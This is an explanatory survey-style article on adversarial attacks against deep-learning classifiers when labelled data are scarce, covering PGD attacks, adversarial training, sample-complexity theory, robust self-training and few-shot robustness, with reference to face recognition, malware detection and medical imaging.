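# Adversarial attacks on deep learning where labelled data are scarce: face recognition, malware detection and medical imaging

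## What is an adversarial attack, and in what sense are labels scarce?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. The model is usually a deep neural network, a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Its parameters, often millions of numbers, come from training on examples with known answers, called labels. A label might record that a photograph shows a panda, that a file is malicious, or that an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. A network can classify almost every ordinary photograph of a panda correctly and still misclassify a copy in which someone has changed each pixel by an amount too small to see.

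An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that the model errs, while its true class stays the same. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term and reported that the same altered images also tended to fool networks with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on different pictures. The idea is older than deep learning. Researchers had fooled spam filters this way by 2004, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent attempt to establish how general the weakness is.

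The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input value. In a digital image with 256 brightness levels, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to eight levels. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, lists other measures, such as the number of values changed or the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs. All of these suit images better than programs. Someone disguising malware needs the file to keep running but doesn't need it to look the same. Someone who wears printed spectacle frames to fool a camera can also make a very visible change.

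These attacks strike a finished model. Poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data instead, is a separate threat.

### Why tiny changes add up

Take a model far simpler than a network. It reads a picture of 10,000 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1, multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the products. A total above zero means "match" and a total below zero means "no match". Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who wants to lower the score darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. One pixel then changes the score by only 0.0002, but all 10,000 push in the same direction:

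$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2.$$

A score of +1 becomes −1. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic curve, the probability of a match falls from 73% to 27%, though no pixel has changed by more than about five brightness levels. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's shift, because roughly half the pixels would raise the score and the rest would lower it.

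Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the score moves by ε·*m*·*n*, so the damage grows with the number of pixels even though the budget ε stays fixed. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. As evidence, they showed that a one-step attack that treats the network as linear made one network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits. The changes were visible but not large enough to make the digits hard for a person to read.

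This account is at best partial for real networks. It assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie within one linear piece of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found it false. The networks were less linear along the direction of attack than along random directions. The sum above therefore shows how small changes can accumulate, but it does not explain why a particular deep network fails on a particular picture.

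### What the attacker knows

The attacker in the example knew the model's parameters, which makes the attack a white-box attack. The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point close to the original input and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each pixel to raise the model's error. It takes a small step in that direction, brings any pixel that has moved outside the budget back within it, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and reached nearly the same error every time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, which is why PGD became a common benchmark.

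A black-box attacker does not know the target model's parameters. The attacker can submit inputs to the target and use its answers to develop the attack; according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Alternatively, the attacker can build or download a surrogate model, prepare the attack using its parameters, and then submit the result to the target. How well this works depends on transferability, the degree to which an attack prepared on one model also succeeds on another. The shared errors that researchers noticed in 2013 were an early sign of transferability.

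NIST treats white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a model against the worst case. It calls black-box attacks the most practical, since they use only the interfaces open to ordinary customers. A white-box success rate of 100% therefore shows how vulnerable the model is in the worst case, but it is a poor predictor of how often an attacker with only those interfaces would succeed.

### Training a model to resist

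Adversarial training is the best-studied defence: the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the attacked inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a single formula, given here for a budget of ε per pixel:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For an input *x* with true label *y*, the inner maximum is the largest model error *L* that any change δ within the budget can cause. Finding that change is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The worst-case error is then averaged over the whole population of examples, 𝒟. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which chooses the parameters θ to make this average as small as possible.

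Adversarial training protects models only partly. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version to cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%. On CIFAR-10, a harder benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy under white-box attack in 2017. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

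Defences have improved since then, but they still reduce accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, all published by 2024, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On average, they classified 87.49% of clean images correctly and 53.44% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most robust model classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the best undefended model classified 99.5% of clean images correctly. CIFAR-10 is also a very favourable setting for defenders because it has thousands of labelled images per class.

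Robust accuracy measures a model's performance only against the attacks tested. NIST describes a history of defences that looked sound until a stronger attack broke them, and recommends testing with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Certified robustness is stronger because it requires a proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's output on a given input.

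Label scarcity matters because the formula includes the label *y*. Adversarial training can produce any number of new inputs, but no new labels. Goodfellow and colleagues compared it to replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. When few points are labelled, the rule has few labels to copy.

### Three kinds of scarcity

"Scarce labels" means something different in each of the three fields.

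In face recognition, there are few photographs of each person. The network may have trained on millions of faces, but they belong to other people. From those faces it learned to turn a face into an embedding, a list of numbers such that similar inputs get similar lists. When a customer enrols with one or two photographs, the system stores their embeddings and later checks whether the embedding of a new photograph is close enough to them. The network may never train on that customer's photographs. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, name face recognition from few images as a case where the usual method of robust training fails.

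In malware detection, by contrast, security companies hold huge archives of old malicious programs but lack labels for the files that appeared this week. A new file has no label until an analyst or an antivirus product classifies it. Antivirus products disagree, and a label may change as evidence comes in. Malware authors also keep altering their programs, so last year's labels are less useful for detecting current malware.

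In medical imaging, scans are often available without expert annotations. Labelling a scan takes a specialist's time, and Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that radiologists disagree even on well-defined tasks. For rare diseases, the scans themselves are also scarce, a shortage that spending more on annotation cannot solve.

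The phrase "annotation budget" comes from *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on detecting cars in aerial photographs, but the problem it describes would be familiar in a hospital. The defender has a ready-made model and fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the place where the model will work, so they cannot use any defence that needs more labels or a separately trained image generator.

These differences affect which evidence is relevant to each field. A result about the size of training sets applies directly to a hospital with 800 annotated scans, but only loosely to a face recognition system that has learned from millions of faces and holds one photograph of each customer. For malware, the age of the labels may matter more than their number.

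### Two ways to make do

Developers have two usual remedies for scarce labels. The first is few-shot learning, which aims to recognise a new class from a handful of labelled examples. Researchers call a task with C classes and K labelled examples per class "C-way K-shot". For example, five rare skin conditions with five photographs each make a 5-way 5-shot task with 25 labels. The labelled examples form the support set, and the new images to classify form the query set.

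Twenty-five pictures are far too few to train a deep network. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning*, explain, the model therefore learns first from a large auxiliary dataset whose classes are all different from the ones it will eventually face. In meta-learning, a common form of this, the developer cuts the auxiliary data into many small practice tasks and trains the model to adapt quickly to each. One simple classifier then averages the embeddings of a class's K examples into a prototype,

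$$p_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in c} f_i,$$

where *f*ᵢ is the embedding of example *i*, and assigns a new image to the class whose prototype it most resembles. With K = 1 the prototype is just the embedding of one photograph, which is close to what happens when a customer enrols a single picture of their face.

The second remedy is to pre-train a model on a large general dataset, or download one that somebody else has trained, and then fine-tune it on the small specific dataset. Medical researchers relied on this early. Finlayson and colleagues observed that nearly all the most successful published systems in medical computer vision started from one of a few models trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled everyday photographs. They built their three test systems, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma, from one of these models, ResNet-50.

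The remedies have since become harder to tell apart. *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* (2022) cites findings that large-scale training followed by fine-tuning can match or beat meta-learning. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) start from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and adapt it with a few examples per class. In both cases, most of what the model has learned comes from someone else's data, often through a pretrained model that anyone can download.

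### The argument

Several authors have concluded that systems built this way are both easier to attack and more worrying when an attack succeeds. Put together from their separate claims, the argument has four premises:

1. **Less labelled data gives less robustness.** Li and colleagues and Lai and colleagues both state that a shortage of examples makes few-shot models more vulnerable, although the second group mainly studies poisoning. The survey by Xiong and colleagues concludes that a model which must be both accurate and robust needs more training samples than one which need only be accurate.
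2. **Reliance on shared models helps attackers.** Finlayson and colleagues argue that if most medical systems descend from the same few networks, an attacker can more easily prepare an attack that transfers. NIST also says that growing reliance on pre-trained models increases vulnerability, though it has tampering with the models and their training data in mind as well.
3. **Someone has a motive.** In medicine, Finlayson and colleagues point to billing fraud and to the money that hangs on drug approvals.
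4. **Errors are costly and slow to notice.** The same authors add that an altered scan is hard to spot when experts would have disagreed about the original, and that hospitals can take years to replace faulty software.

The premise about labelled data combines two claims. The first is that a model trained with fewer labels is easier to fool. The second is that the defender may lack the data that adversarial training needs, as Goldblum and colleagues maintain. Either could be true without the other. For example, a model trained on a small dataset might be no more fragile than an undefended model trained on a large one, but its owner might still have no good way to make it more robust.

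An attacker's motive does not depend on how many labels exist. Insurers would attract fraud no matter how many annotated scans they used to train their models. The premise about slow discovery is loosely tied to scarcity, at least in medicine, because disagreement among specialists about a scan makes labels expensive and mistakes hard to catch.

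## Does a robust classifier need more labelled data than an accurate one?

For at least one simple kind of data, a robust classifier needs more labelled examples than an accurate one, and better training methods cannot remove that need. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showing that a learner can need far more labelled examples to classify attacked inputs than to classify ordinary ones. It is less clear how far the proof applies to photographs, programs and scans, and later experiments suggest that it explains less of the weakness of real networks than it first seemed to.

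### One labelled example, with and without an attacker

The proof concerns two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. An input is a list of *d* numbers, generated as

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g,$$

where *y* is the label, θ is a fixed list of numbers of size about 1 that the learner does not know, and *g* is fresh random noise from a bell curve (a Gaussian). Class +1 is therefore a round cloud of points centred on θ, and class −1 is the same cloud centred on −θ. The noise level σ grows as the fourth root of *d*. In high dimensions a single entry carries almost no information about the class, and the learner has to add up weak evidence from all of them.

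One labelled example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear model, like the 10,000-pixel model in the earlier example. The part of the weights that matches θ contributes about *d* to a new input's score. The noise contributes a random amount of typical size σ²√*d*, which is a small fraction of *d* if σ is small enough. Schmidt and colleagues show that, with high probability, this classifier misclassifies at most 1% of ordinary inputs.

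As in that example, an attacker who shifts every entry by ε in the harmful direction lowers the score by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. Weights copied from one example are mostly noise, so each has a size of about σ, and the attacker gains about εσ*d*. That outweighs the signal as soon as ε exceeds roughly 1/σ. More examples help because averaging *n* of them shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√*n*. The signal wins again once *n* exceeds roughly ε²σ², and since σ² grows as √*d*,

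$$n \;\propto\; \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

This rough calculation explains why averaging works, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that it achieves at most 1% robust error. Their main theorem shows that if *n* is below a constant times ε²√*d*/log *d*, any learning method has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/*d*). When *d* is large, such a method does at best slightly better than a classifier that always answers "+1", which is right half the time under any attack.

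The theorem does not specify its constants, so it gives the rate at which the required number of labelled examples grows, but not the number itself. Doubling ε quadruples the number of examples needed. At a fixed ε, going from 784 inputs (a 28×28 grey image of a digit) to 150,528 (a 224×224 colour photograph) multiplies √*d* by about 14. The lower bound rises only about eightfold because of its logarithm.

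These ratios also assume that the noise in each entry grows with the size of the image. The number of labels needed grows with ε²σ², and √*d* appears only because the theorem sets the noise near the highest level at which one example still suffices for ordinary accuracy. Photographs with more pixels but no more noise in each pixel would not need 14 times the labels. Schmidt and colleagues say that real images may be much less noisy than those in their model.

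### Why every learning method fails

The proof depends on how much anyone could learn about θ from *n* examples. The best estimate of θ is a list *z*, found by multiplying each example by its label, averaging the results and shrinking that average towards zero. When the examples are few and noisy, the shrinkage is severe, so every entry of *z* is small. As far as anyone can tell from these examples, new inputs come from two identical clouds, centred on *z* for class +1 and on −*z* for class −1.

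If no entry of *z* is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract *z* from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so every classifier errs half the time on average. The logarithm in the bound comes from the condition on the largest entry, because the largest of *d* random numbers increases slowly with *d*.

The attacker in this argument computes one shift per class from the training examples, without looking at the classifier. These shifts defeat every method trained on those examples, so the attack transfers between classifiers even though no neural network is involved. The bound also covers a crude form of drift, in which the class centre moves by up to ε per entry between training and use.

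### Data for which the penalty disappears

In Schmidt and colleagues' other model, every entry of an input is either +1 or −1. The two classes have exactly opposite prototypes, and an input agrees with its own prototype at each entry slightly more than half the time. They set the difficulty so that training on one example again gives at most 1% ordinary error. Linear classifiers again need roughly √*d* examples to withstand attack.

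Rounding the input before classifying it removes the need for extra data. The model replaces every entry of zero or more with +1 and every negative entry with −1. An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot push an entry across zero, so rounding restores the original input exactly, and one example is also enough to reach 1% robust error.

Something similar happens with real images that are nearly black and white. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, a built-in thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training examples a network needed for robustness. With this layer, networks came close to the best results of 2018 at ε = 0.1. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take every intermediate value.

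How much extra labelled data robustness requires therefore depends on the data, and two tasks that are equally easy without an attacker can need vastly different amounts with one. Malware detection may not be among the tasks that need little extra, even when its features are yes-or-no, because rounding doesn't help against an attacker who adds or removes a feature outright. Xiong and colleagues also warn that most proofs in this field rest on simple artificial distributions and most experiments use images, so neither the need for extra data nor the remedy for it automatically carries over to programs.

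### Real pictures in 2018

Schmidt and colleagues tested the theory on real data using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. They trained networks on random, class-balanced subsets of increasing size and defended them by adversarial training with PGD. For each size they kept the best result over all training settings, to measure the dataset rather than one particular network. On all three, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more examples than reaching the same accuracy on clean images. SVHN was large enough to show the curves flattening, and ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

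The results were most striking on CIFAR-10, where the network fitted its training images fully, even under attack, but reached only 47% robust accuracy on new images, against about 87% ordinary accuracy. The paper concluded that CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, might be too small to train a standard network robustly.

That was a reasonable interpretation in 2018, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from the possibility that the images contained enough information and the training methods of the time failed to extract it.

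### Doing without most of the labels

A labelled example consists of an input and a label, and the two need not be equally scarce. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argued that robustness mainly demands stability, meaning that inputs close to each other should get the same answer. A developer can check that without knowing the right answer. Their training objective makes the point visible:

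$$L_{\text{robust}} = -\log p(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary error on the clean input and uses the label *y*. The second measures, without using a label, how far the model's probabilities can move when an attacker changes *x* to *x′* within the budget. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

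The ordinary term still needs some label for every input, and the method, robust self-training, supplies it in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary, undefended classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use that classifier to label the unlabelled examples. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train the final model adversarially on both sets together.

Pseudo-labelling works because ordinary accuracy requires few labels. In the Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues proved that a robust learner needs only as many true labels as ordinary accuracy requires. The remaining examples can be unlabelled, and their number grows at the same rate as in the fully labelled case. Wrong pseudo-labels cancel only some of the right ones. If two thirds are right, the average still points towards θ at a third of its full strength, and adding inputs reduces the noise. The theorem uses 72 times as many inputs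 as the matching guarantee for labelled data, but both numbers are only shown to be sufficient, and fewer inputs may be enough.

Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 from 55.4% to 62.5%, and ordinary accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. Even with all but 8,000 of the labels removed, training with the extra images gave higher robust accuracy than training on the 50,000 labelled images alone.

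That last result makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The extra pictures came from a pool of 80 million, most of which show nothing in the ten classes. The researchers picked the relevant ones with a classifier trained to recognise those classes, so they had already used the removed labels to choose the data.

SVHN allows a cleaner test because it comes with true labels for its extra images, which the researchers could hide and then restore:

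| Training data (SVHN, ε = 4/255) | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| All 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the inputs. Whether robustness or accuracy improved more depends on whether one compares the points gained or the percentage of errors removed. From the top row of the table to the bottom, robust accuracy rose by about 11 points and ordinary accuracy by about 3, but ordinary errors fell by 53% and errors under attack by 45%.

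In principle, a hospital's large archive of unannotated scans may matter more for training a robust classifier than the labels it lacks.

### When pseudo-labels mislead

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) explains that self-training works because the ordinary model, which is trained first, generalises well. Its guessed labels therefore contain few errors, and robust training copies its behaviour across more of the data. Robust training also copies any systematic errors the ordinary model makes.

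This could easily happen with rare classes. If a disease is present in one scan in 1,000, and the first classifier detects 90% of the sick and correctly clears 95% of the healthy, then in an archive of 100,000 scans it would flag 90 of the 100 sick patients and 4,995 healthy ones. More than 98% of the pseudo-labels for the disease would be wrong. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes two equally common classes, and neither does the CIFAR-10 experiment, which used 50,000 extra pictures for every class. A hospital could raise the threshold for flagging a scan, but it would then miss some of the few true cases.

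New malware poses a different problem, because a classifier trained on last year's files may consistently label an unfamiliar family as harmless. Such errors don't average out as data accumulate, as random ones would. Adversarial training on those pseudo-labels would then train the final model to keep classifying the family as harmless even when someone perturbs the file. This is an inference from how the method works, and neither the theorem nor the image experiments test it, but it seems a serious obstacle to using robust self-training on new files.

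Irrelevant data are a milder problem. Carmon and colleagues calculate that if only a fraction *r* of the unlabelled inputs are relevant to the task, the number of relevant inputs needed grows by a factor of 1/*r*, so the total number of unlabelled inputs must grow by a factor of 1/*r*². If half the data are irrelevant, four times as many inputs are needed. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, mixtures with 50% irrelevant images still improved robustness noticeably.

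### Generated pictures and the present record

Since then developers have found a substitute for collecting more pictures, which is to generate them. A diffusion model is a program that learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise step by step. Developers train one on CIFAR-10, have it produce millions of new pictures in the ten classes, and use those in adversarial training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, collected results for this recipe at a budget of 8/255:

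| Generated pictures | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The networks and the length of training differ between rows, so the table overstates the effect of the pictures alone. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by keeping the network and training length fixed and varying only the mixture of real and generated pictures. Generated pictures raised robust accuracy by about 17 points, from 56.85% with real pictures alone to 73.77% with 90% generated pictures and 73.56% with no real pictures. These figures come from a 40-step PGD attack, which is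 weaker than AutoAttack, and the network was a vision transformer, a type known for needing a lot of data.

The highest figure is still the 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison of July 2026, which draws on the public leaderboard RobustBench. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reached it without more data, by taking a finished model with 73.71% and adding a filter before each activation function, the simple non-linear step between layers. When an internal signal is close to its average over the training set, the filter replaces it with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. The filter also blocks the gradient in that range, which can make a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients, which provides some protection against this error, but the gain of about 1.5 percentage points still warrants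 a little caution.

Much of the gap on CIFAR-10 in 2018 was probably due to a failure of training rather than a shortage of labels, since adding generated pictures helped a great deal. Huang and colleagues note that the recipe uses no additional real data to train the generator. Schmidt's theorem applies to any learning method, including one that fits a generator to the same 50,000 labelled pictures. If those pictures had contained too little information in the theorem's sense, generating more from them could not have helped.

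These results may not apply to a clinic with 800 scans. The generator itself learned from 5,000 labelled pictures per class, and none of these experiments shows that a few hundred would be enough. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also reviews evidence that a larger training set helps less when the generated data are of low quality.

CIFAR-100 gives a hint of what happens with fewer labels per class, because it has as many photographs as CIFAR-10 but spreads them over 100 classes instead of 10. In Bunzel's figures, the best undefended model's accuracy drops only from 99.5% on CIFAR-10 to 96.08% on CIFAR-100, while the record accuracy under AutoAttack that Amini and colleagues report drops from 75.28% to 44.78%. Some of that fall must come from having 100 similar classes to confuse, and the comparison can't separate this from the effect of having fewer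 examples of each class.

### What more data does not buy

A large training set does not by itself protect a model from attack. Carmon and colleagues also trained a network on their 550,000 CIFAR-10 pictures without any defence. It classified 96.4% of clean images correctly, but 0% under their strongest attack.

An undefended network trained on plenty of labelled data is already about as easy to fool as it can be under white-box attack, which undercuts the idea that fewer labels make a model easier to fool. The evidence does support the idea that a defender with few examples has less to train with.

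Even for defended models the returns diminish. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a formula to their errors:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures, and *B* and *E* get smaller as the pictures get more realistic. Unlimited data would remove only the middle term. Their best model used 300 million generated pictures and reached 74% under AutoAttack. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best model used. The details of such a long extrapolation deserve little trust, but the record under AutoAttack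 has risen by less than two points since.

The ceiling is partly an artefact of the test. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack had changed roughly one in ten so much that it no longer fitted its original label and so was not strictly an adversarial example.

The theorem shows that scarcity of data can be enough to cause adversarial examples, but not that it is the only cause or even the main one. Xiong and colleagues list other properties of data that affect robustness, including classes that lie close together and wrong labels in the training set. Wrong labels are a problem for medicine, where specialists disagree about how to label cases. For some distributions, vulnerability is unavoidable however many examples the learner sees. Carmon and colleagues mention theoretical work on cases where enough data exist, but there may be no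 computationally efficient way to find the robust classifier.

Schmidt and colleagues also point out that their bound applies to a learner that has to cope with almost any possible θ, and that a learner with reliable prior knowledge of which values of θ are likely could manage with fewer examples. Few-shot learners try to get such knowledge from their auxiliary classes, so we cannot predict from the theorem alone how well they will withstand attack.

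## What happens when a model learns a new class from a handful of examples?

An undefended few-shot model fails completely under white-box attack on ordinary photographs, and adversarial training on the handful of new examples barely helps. Building in robustness earlier, while the model trains on its auxiliary classes, helps more because some of that robustness carries over to classes the model has never seen. On the usual benchmarks, the best-tested methods of this kind keep roughly half of their accuracy under attack.

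### Learning how to adapt

Mini-ImageNet, the most common benchmark, has 100 classes, each with 600 small everyday photographs. Researchers train on 64 of the classes, use 16 to choose settings and keep 20 for the final test. A 5-way 5-shot test task uses five of those 20 classes. It has a support set of 25 labelled pictures, five from each class, and a query set of new pictures to classify.

Meta-learning trains the model on such tasks, drawn from the 64 training classes, in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model adapts to one practice task using that task's support set. In the outer loop, the developer measures the adapted model's error on the query set and changes the model's starting parameters so that the next adaptation works better. This requires computing the gradient through the adaptation, to find how a small change in the starting parameters would have changed the error.

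Meta-learning methods differ mainly in what the inner loop changes. MAML adjusts every parameter of the network, while ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet keep the embedding network fixed and fit only a small classifier on top of it. ProtoNet averages each class's embeddings into a prototype, R2-D2 fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and MetaOptNet fits a support vector machine, which places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the labelled examples.

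Only the new classes are short of labels, since the 64 training classes supply 38,400 labelled pictures.

### From 78% to zero

Goldblum and colleagues attacked the query images with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0.00% for ProtoNet (from 70.23%), R2-D2 (from 73.02%) and MetaOptNet (from 78.12%), despite MetaOptNet's wide margins between classes.

This result does not show that scarce data caused the collapse, because undefended networks trained on plenty of data also collapse under attack. The one Carmon and colleagues trained did, and in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet drops from 59.69% to 1.15%. When every score is close to zero, nobody can tell whether having fewer labels reduced robustness.

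On Omniglot, an easier dataset of handwritten characters, more labels went with more robustness. An undefended MAML model's accuracy under attack rose from 68.46% with one example per character to 82.28% with five, while its clean accuracy rose only from 91.50% to 97.12%. But on Mini-ImageNet, MAML scored 0.03% under attack with either one or five examples per class. The kind of picture mattered far more than the number of labels, much as it did for the nearly black-and-white digits in the experiments of Schmidt and colleagues.

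### Adversarial querying

Goldblum and colleagues tried running adversarial training on the support pictures as the model learned new classes, using MAML on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet. This raised robust accuracy from 0.03% to only 1.55% and reduced clean accuracy from 60.25% to 32.45%.

Their own method, adversarial querying, puts the attack inside meta-learning instead:

1. Draw a practice task from the training classes, with support and query pictures.
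2. Adapt the model on the clean support pictures.
3. Attack the query pictures with PGD, using the parameters of the adapted model.
4. Change the starting parameters to reduce the error on the attacked query pictures, computing the gradient back through the adaptation in step 2.

As a formula, this is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(A(\theta,S),\, x+\delta,\, y\big)\Big],$$

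where *A*(θ, *S*) stands for the parameters that result from adapting θ to the support set *S*. In ordinary adversarial training the attacker faces θ itself. Here the attacker faces the adapted model, and the average runs over many small tasks.

The method attacks only the query pictures because they stand in for future inputs. The model will adapt on examples its owner trusts and then face inputs that an attacker has altered. Li and colleagues also assume an attacker who can alter any query picture but cannot reach the support set. Attacking only the support pictures would instead prepare the model to classify clean pictures after a robust adaptation.

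Attacking both the support and query sets during training doubles the number of attacks to compute, and it brought no benefit. With MAML on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, robust accuracy was 22.55% when both sets were attacked and 23.07% when only the query set was. On Omniglot, unless adversarial training was also run for every new task, the model trained with both sets attacked scored only 77.73% under attack, compared with 95.85% for the model trained with only the query set attacked.

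Goldblum and colleagues compared adversarial querying with two alternatives, robust transfer learning and ADML. In robust transfer learning, the developer trains the embedding network on all the training classes at once with ordinary adversarial training, then fits R2-D2's classifier to the new classes. ADML is an earlier defence built on MAML.

| Method (5-shot Mini-ImageNet) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
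|---|---|---|
| R2-D2, undefended | 73.02% | 0.00% |
| ADML | 47.75% | 18.49% |
| Robust transfer learning, R2-D2 classifier | 39.13% | 25.33% |
| Adversarial querying, R2-D2 | 57.87% | 31.52% |

Adversarial querying has higher clean and robust accuracy than both alternatives, but it was run on R2-D2, which is a better few-shot learner than the MAML used by ADML. When run on MAML, adversarial querying reached 33.45% clean and 23.07% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was then less than 5 points higher than ADML's, and its clean accuracy was 14 points lower.

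The comparison with transfer learning is better supported. When the researchers restarted PGD from 20 random points, accuracy under attack fell only to 30.31% for adversarial querying, but to 19.75% for robust transfer learning.

The defence lowered R2-D2's clean accuracy by 15 points and made each pass through the training data take 2.7 times as long. For MetaOptNet, each pass took 4.7 times as long.

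A robust accuracy of 31.52% is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that always gives the same answer in a five-way task is right 20% of the time, even under attack. With only one labelled picture per class, adversarial querying had a robust accuracy of 20.59% with R2-D2, 18.37% with MetaOptNet and 17.69% with ProtoNet. None of the three was meaningfully better under attack than the constant answer, although all three beat it on clean pictures.

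Going from one example to five raised R2-D2's clean accuracy from 37.91% to 57.87% and its robust accuracy from 20.59% to 31.52%. In both cases the model kept 54% of its clean accuracy under attack, so the extra labels seem to have made it better at the task in general but not proportionally more robust.

### A simpler recipe

Three years later, Subramanya and Pirsiavash argued in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* that none of this was necessary. They ran ordinary adversarial training once, on all the training classes together, and averaged the network's parameters over the course of training. Then they froze the network and built a classifier from prototypes, without making adversarial versions of the new examples.

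Their prototypes borrow from the training classes. For a new example with embedding *z*, they find the *m* training classes whose average embeddings *b*ᵢ are closest and compute

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m+1}\Big(z + \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\Big).$$

With several examples per class, they average the results. They found *m* = 2 worked best, so two thirds of the weight in each new class's prototype comes from other classes. A single photograph gives a noisy estimate of its class, and the averages from other classes make that estimate more stable. This is one example of the prior knowledge that Schmidt and colleagues had in mind.

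On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet with a ResNet-18 network, this recipe reached 61.30% clean and 33.41% robust accuracy, compared with 59.32% and 32.18% for adversarial querying on the same network. Both robust figures are averages over 1,000 tasks under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, each with a margin of error of about half a point. The lead in robust accuracy is small but larger than the margins of error. It also depends on the choice of classifier, because a plain linear classifier on the same frozen network reached only 30.63% robust accuracy, less than adversarial querying.

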